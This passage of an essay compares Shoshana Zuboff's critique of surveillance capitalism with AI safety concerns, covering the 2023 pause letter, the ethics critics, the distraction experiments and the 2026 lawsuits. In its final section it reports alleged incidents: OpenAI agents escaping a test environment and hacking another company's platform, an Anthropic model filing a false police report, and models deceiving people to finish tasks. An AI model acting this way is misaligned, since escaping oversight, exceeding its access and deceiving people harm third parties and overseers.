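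Morozov was writing before the current race between AI laboratories, but his account fits it better than Zuboff's does. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless concludes from the filing that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz is a critic who thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. But if this reading is right, competition is pushing the company towards a risk that it takes seriously, and behavioural surplus plays no part in that pressure.

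Competition explains why a laboratory might release a system before understanding it, but not why the system would be dangerous. Morozov's account therefore needs the argument about misalignment as much as Zuboff's does. Competition also isn't unique to capitalism, since a public laboratory might hurry because a rival government had one too.

### Harm now and harm later

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, weakens the common contrast between Zuboff's worries about the present and AI safety researchers' worries about the future. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which involve a sudden, overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. These smaller harms interact and wear down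 a society's ability to recover. Eventually a shock that the society might once have survived, such as a cyberattack on power grids, causes an irreversible collapse.

If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on disinformation today may be reducing existential risk. Zuboff's theory similarly describes four stages that build on one another. She calls the surrender of information to surveillance capitalism a "meta-crisis" because it obstructs solutions to all other crises. A society that cannot agree on facts would presumably struggle to agree on rules for dangerous AI.

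Zuboff's evidence that the damage is accumulating is mixed. She notes that the share of people living in autocracies rose from 48% in 2010 to 68% in 2020, and she calls disinformation on social media, principally Facebook, a key mechanism. But most of that rise came when V-Dem, the Swedish institute behind the figures, reclassified India as an autocracy, since India has about 18% of the world's population. Facebook may have contributed to the change in India, but the global figure cannot show that it did.

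Kasirzadeh describes a possible path to collapse but does not estimate how likely it is. The scenario also leaves a disagreement over timing. Accumulating harm gives people warnings they can respond to while their institutions still work, but a decisive catastrophe may allow no second attempt, so precautions have to be in place before it happens. Zuboff writes, "What is done by people can be undone by people," but safety researchers fear a point after which that will no longer be true.

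### What each remedy would leave untouched

Zuboff wants to abolish the secret, large-scale extraction of human data and to write people's rights over knowledge about themselves into law. She considers it a waste of time to regulate what companies do with the data afterwards. "No amount of regulation can turn this spider into a swan," she writes, and she compares such regulation to limiting how many hours a five-year-old may work in a factory. The Facebook engineers' document supports this view well, because a company that cannot trace its data cannot obey detailed rules about using it.

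Zuboff had hopes for the European Union's AI Act, but it could be only a step, because it does not abolish the collection of behavioural data. It does deal with part of what worries each side. The Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and its accompanying code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

AI safety researchers favour work on alignment, tests for dangerous behaviour and, in some cases, limits on development, including the pauses and bans that several open letters have called for. These remedies mostly target different things from Zuboff's.

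| Remedy | What it could prevent | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Abolishing data extraction | Ads and campaigns that exploit secret knowledge of people | Misalignment in a system trained on other data |
| Alignment research | Systems that pursue goals nobody intended | Harmful orders from the owner of an obedient system |
| Testing before release | The release of systems with dangers that testers can find | Dangers that tests miss, and harmful uses that the law allows |
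| Limits on development | More capable systems, for as long as the limits hold | Surveillance and manipulation with existing systems |

How much abolition would slow AI depends on what counts as extraction. Zuboff has described the training of ChatGPT as theft, and a ban on using people's writing without permission would have affected every leading laboratory. A narrower ban on behavioural data would hardly affect a developer that licensed its text and trained its models on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a company may collect a user's thumbs-up, which is a practical form of Lucas's objection.

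Breaking up the largest companies would satisfy neither side. Zuboff sees little use in replacing two surveillance capitalists with ten, and a safety researcher might fear that more competitors would speed up the race to develop AI.

Among AI safety remedies, limits on development are the closest to the abolition Zuboff calls for, since both would ban an activity that other reformers want to supervise. But a limit on the most capable systems would not affect Facebook's News Feed, which caused harm in 2018 with much weaker technology.

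## Zuboff's place in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Zuboff has objected for years to leaving such decisions to unelected tech leaders. Yet some of the technology industry's best-known critics rejected the letter.

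### The pause letter and its critics

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argues that large language models string words together without understanding them and absorb the prejudices in their training text. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

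DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the open letter calling for a pause, attributes harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Its four authors wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. The pause would have done little to advance these aims because, as Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains, it did not cover systems already on the market. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

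Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a similar criticism of Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI might learn to destroy humanity. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker told Fast Company that she was stunned, because present harms fall hardest on people who already have little power, including Black people, women and disabled people. She thought the corporations that control AI were the more pressing danger.

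Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at launch, according to Goudarzi (2023), including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail. Fortune (2023) noted that the new statement had hardly more detail and left out the contentious call for a pause. Executives could sign it without changing their plans, which gave the ethics critics reason to be suspicious. But this does not show whether the danger is real, and many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell.

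AI safety advocates reply that society can work on both present harms and existential risks. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, director Dan Hendrycks calls for action on the threat to human existence while the world deals with misinformation and malicious use. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for American policies on both present harms and emerging threats. Hinton later told Fortune that company owners were pursuing short-term profits, a view close to Whittaker's, but he still put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

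### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The charge of distraction is partly a claim about public opinion, which researchers can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results.

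Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that alarming stories about extinction distract readers from discrimination or misinformation. In a summary for the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

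The experiments tested the effect of reading a few headlines, which is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. They also didn't measure how institutions divide limited resources. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Critics of the safety movement can point to the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on the most capable models. More than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions, complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI already affected. But in autumn 2025, California adopted a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from advanced models within weeks of each other. Neither case shows what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

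The safety movement may have its own reason to talk about more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the threat to their own lives. They say people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

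### Where Zuboff stands

Zuboff is closer to the ethics critics. She writes mostly about harm that companies have already done, and she blames the companies more than the machines. She has most in common with Whittaker. In a Slate interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker describes AI as a set of statistical systems that companies train on data gathered through surveillance.

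Fairness researchers often study bias in a system, whereas Zuboff criticizes the economic order that uses it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst of them was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A company could respond by making its program equally accurate for everyone, but on Zuboff's theory that would give it a better instrument for collecting data about everyone. Gebru's reply to the pause letter shows that she would hardly be satisfied with equal accuracy either.

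Zuboff also makes larger claims than most fairness researchers. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* she compares what surveillance capitalism does to human nature with what industry did to the natural world, and she fears that people will lose their humanity as a result. Safety researchers also consider harms to whole civilisations, but Zuboff describes people who survive without the freedom to direct their own lives, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to extinction.

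These claims expose her to a criticism that the ethics camp usually makes of the safety camp. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and then presents them as dangers. He used Zuboff as an example, and Doctorow's objection to her is much the same. Gebru and her colleagues made this complaint about AI safety when they accused the pause letter of AI hype. Zuboff therefore agrees more with the safety researchers than with many of their critics about how powerful the technology is.

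Lists of signatories are weak evidence of Zuboff's position. Her name is not among the first 50 on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, does not include Zuboff among the best-known signatories, but does include Daron Acemoglu, an economist whose work she uses. The figures for the first and third statements below come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* and a later count by the institute.

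| Statement | What it asks for | Signatures | Zuboff's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 | Unconfirmed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | More than 350 at launch | Not among the first 50 names |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 | Not among the signatories named in the announcement |

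Zuboff could have signed any of the three without appearing among the prominent names. If she did not sign, she may have disagreed with the wording or not been invited.

### Zuboff's objection to separating harms

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff objects to treating "control over AI" and disinformation as separate crises. In her theory, disinformation belongs to the first stage of surveillance capitalism and control over AI to the second. She argues that people who work on only one of these problems are addressing an effect without addressing its cause.

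This objection could apply to both AI ethics and AI safety, though Zuboff does not direct it at either. An ethics researcher who persuades a company to correct a biased model has not changed how the company makes its money, and neither has a safety researcher who makes the model more obedient. Zuboff might add that the separation between the two fields suits companies, which can hire one team for fairness and another for alignment while they keep collecting data.

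The objection works only if the harms share a cause. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than 20 people. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but the messages were encrypted and no algorithm ranked them to hold people's attention. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. Disinformation can evidently do great damage without behavioural surplus, and a narrow remedy can be worth having. A safety researcher could make the same argument about misalignment, citing OpenAI's boat-racing player.

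### Attempts to join the two concerns

In "Can Humanity Survive AI?", an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that critics of capitalism should take existential risk seriously. He acknowledged trade-offs between work on present harm and work on extinction, but he thought the more important conflict was between enormous companies that want AI to be more powerful and profitable and civil society groups whose values get in the way of profit. Like Morozov, Lovely blamed ordinary capitalism, so his argument also applies to laboratories that sell no ads. His division between companies and civil society is a little too neat, because many alignment researchers work for the companies.

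The Center for Humane Technology worked on social media before it turned to AI. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded it in 2018 to oppose apps that compete for people's attention, and he and Zuboff both appear in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In March 2023 Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, and said its fairly simple algorithms had done serious damage because companies were racing for attention. They called chatbots and image generators the second contact, and said companies were now racing to release them.

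Like Lovely's argument, this connects the two camps more easily than Zuboff's theory does. But critics of AI hype could fault the talk's opening statistic, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control, because fewer than 200 researchers had answered the survey question behind it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) combines demands from both sides. It would prohibit superintelligence on much the same terms as the 2025 statement and require an off-switch for powerful systems. It also opposes AI monopolies and would stop AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles and reports that Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, helped coordinate the project. Whittaker endorsed the declaration three years after dismissing Hinton's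 warnings as a distraction. The Center for Humane Technology and Stuart Russell also endorsed it, but Zuboff did not.

One principle, which comes close to Zuboff's theory, would let people delete their personal data from AI training sets and from "derived inferences", which would seem to include what she calls prediction products. She would probably still find it too weak, because it does not abolish data collection. The coalition has not had to choose among its principles. Its endorsers range from the American Federation of Teachers to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and they may disagree about which principles to put first if a legislature will take up only a few of the 34.

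### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

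*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose fourth plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, begins with an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. The complaint also mentions a false report an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper could call powerful digital minds imaginary, but these incidents make loss of control a present harm as well as a future one.

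The plaintiffs are using consumer law, which is often used against corporate misconduct, to seek the kind of halt that some AI safety advocates want. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to the use of property such as computer systems. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work. They presumably make this claim because California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. A judge may doubt that the law lets a court stop a whole line of technology.

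State governments have also combined the two concerns. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also asked for an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

On 15 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, as the state's Attorney General announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The reasoning in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* resembles Zuboff's reply to Schmidt that surveillance capitalism, not search engines, retains people's data. The state rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment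 without proper oversight. But it also says that the models behave unpredictably and can deceive people to complete a task. The case supports Zuboff's habit of looking for the human decision behind a machine, but it has little to do with surveillance capitalism.
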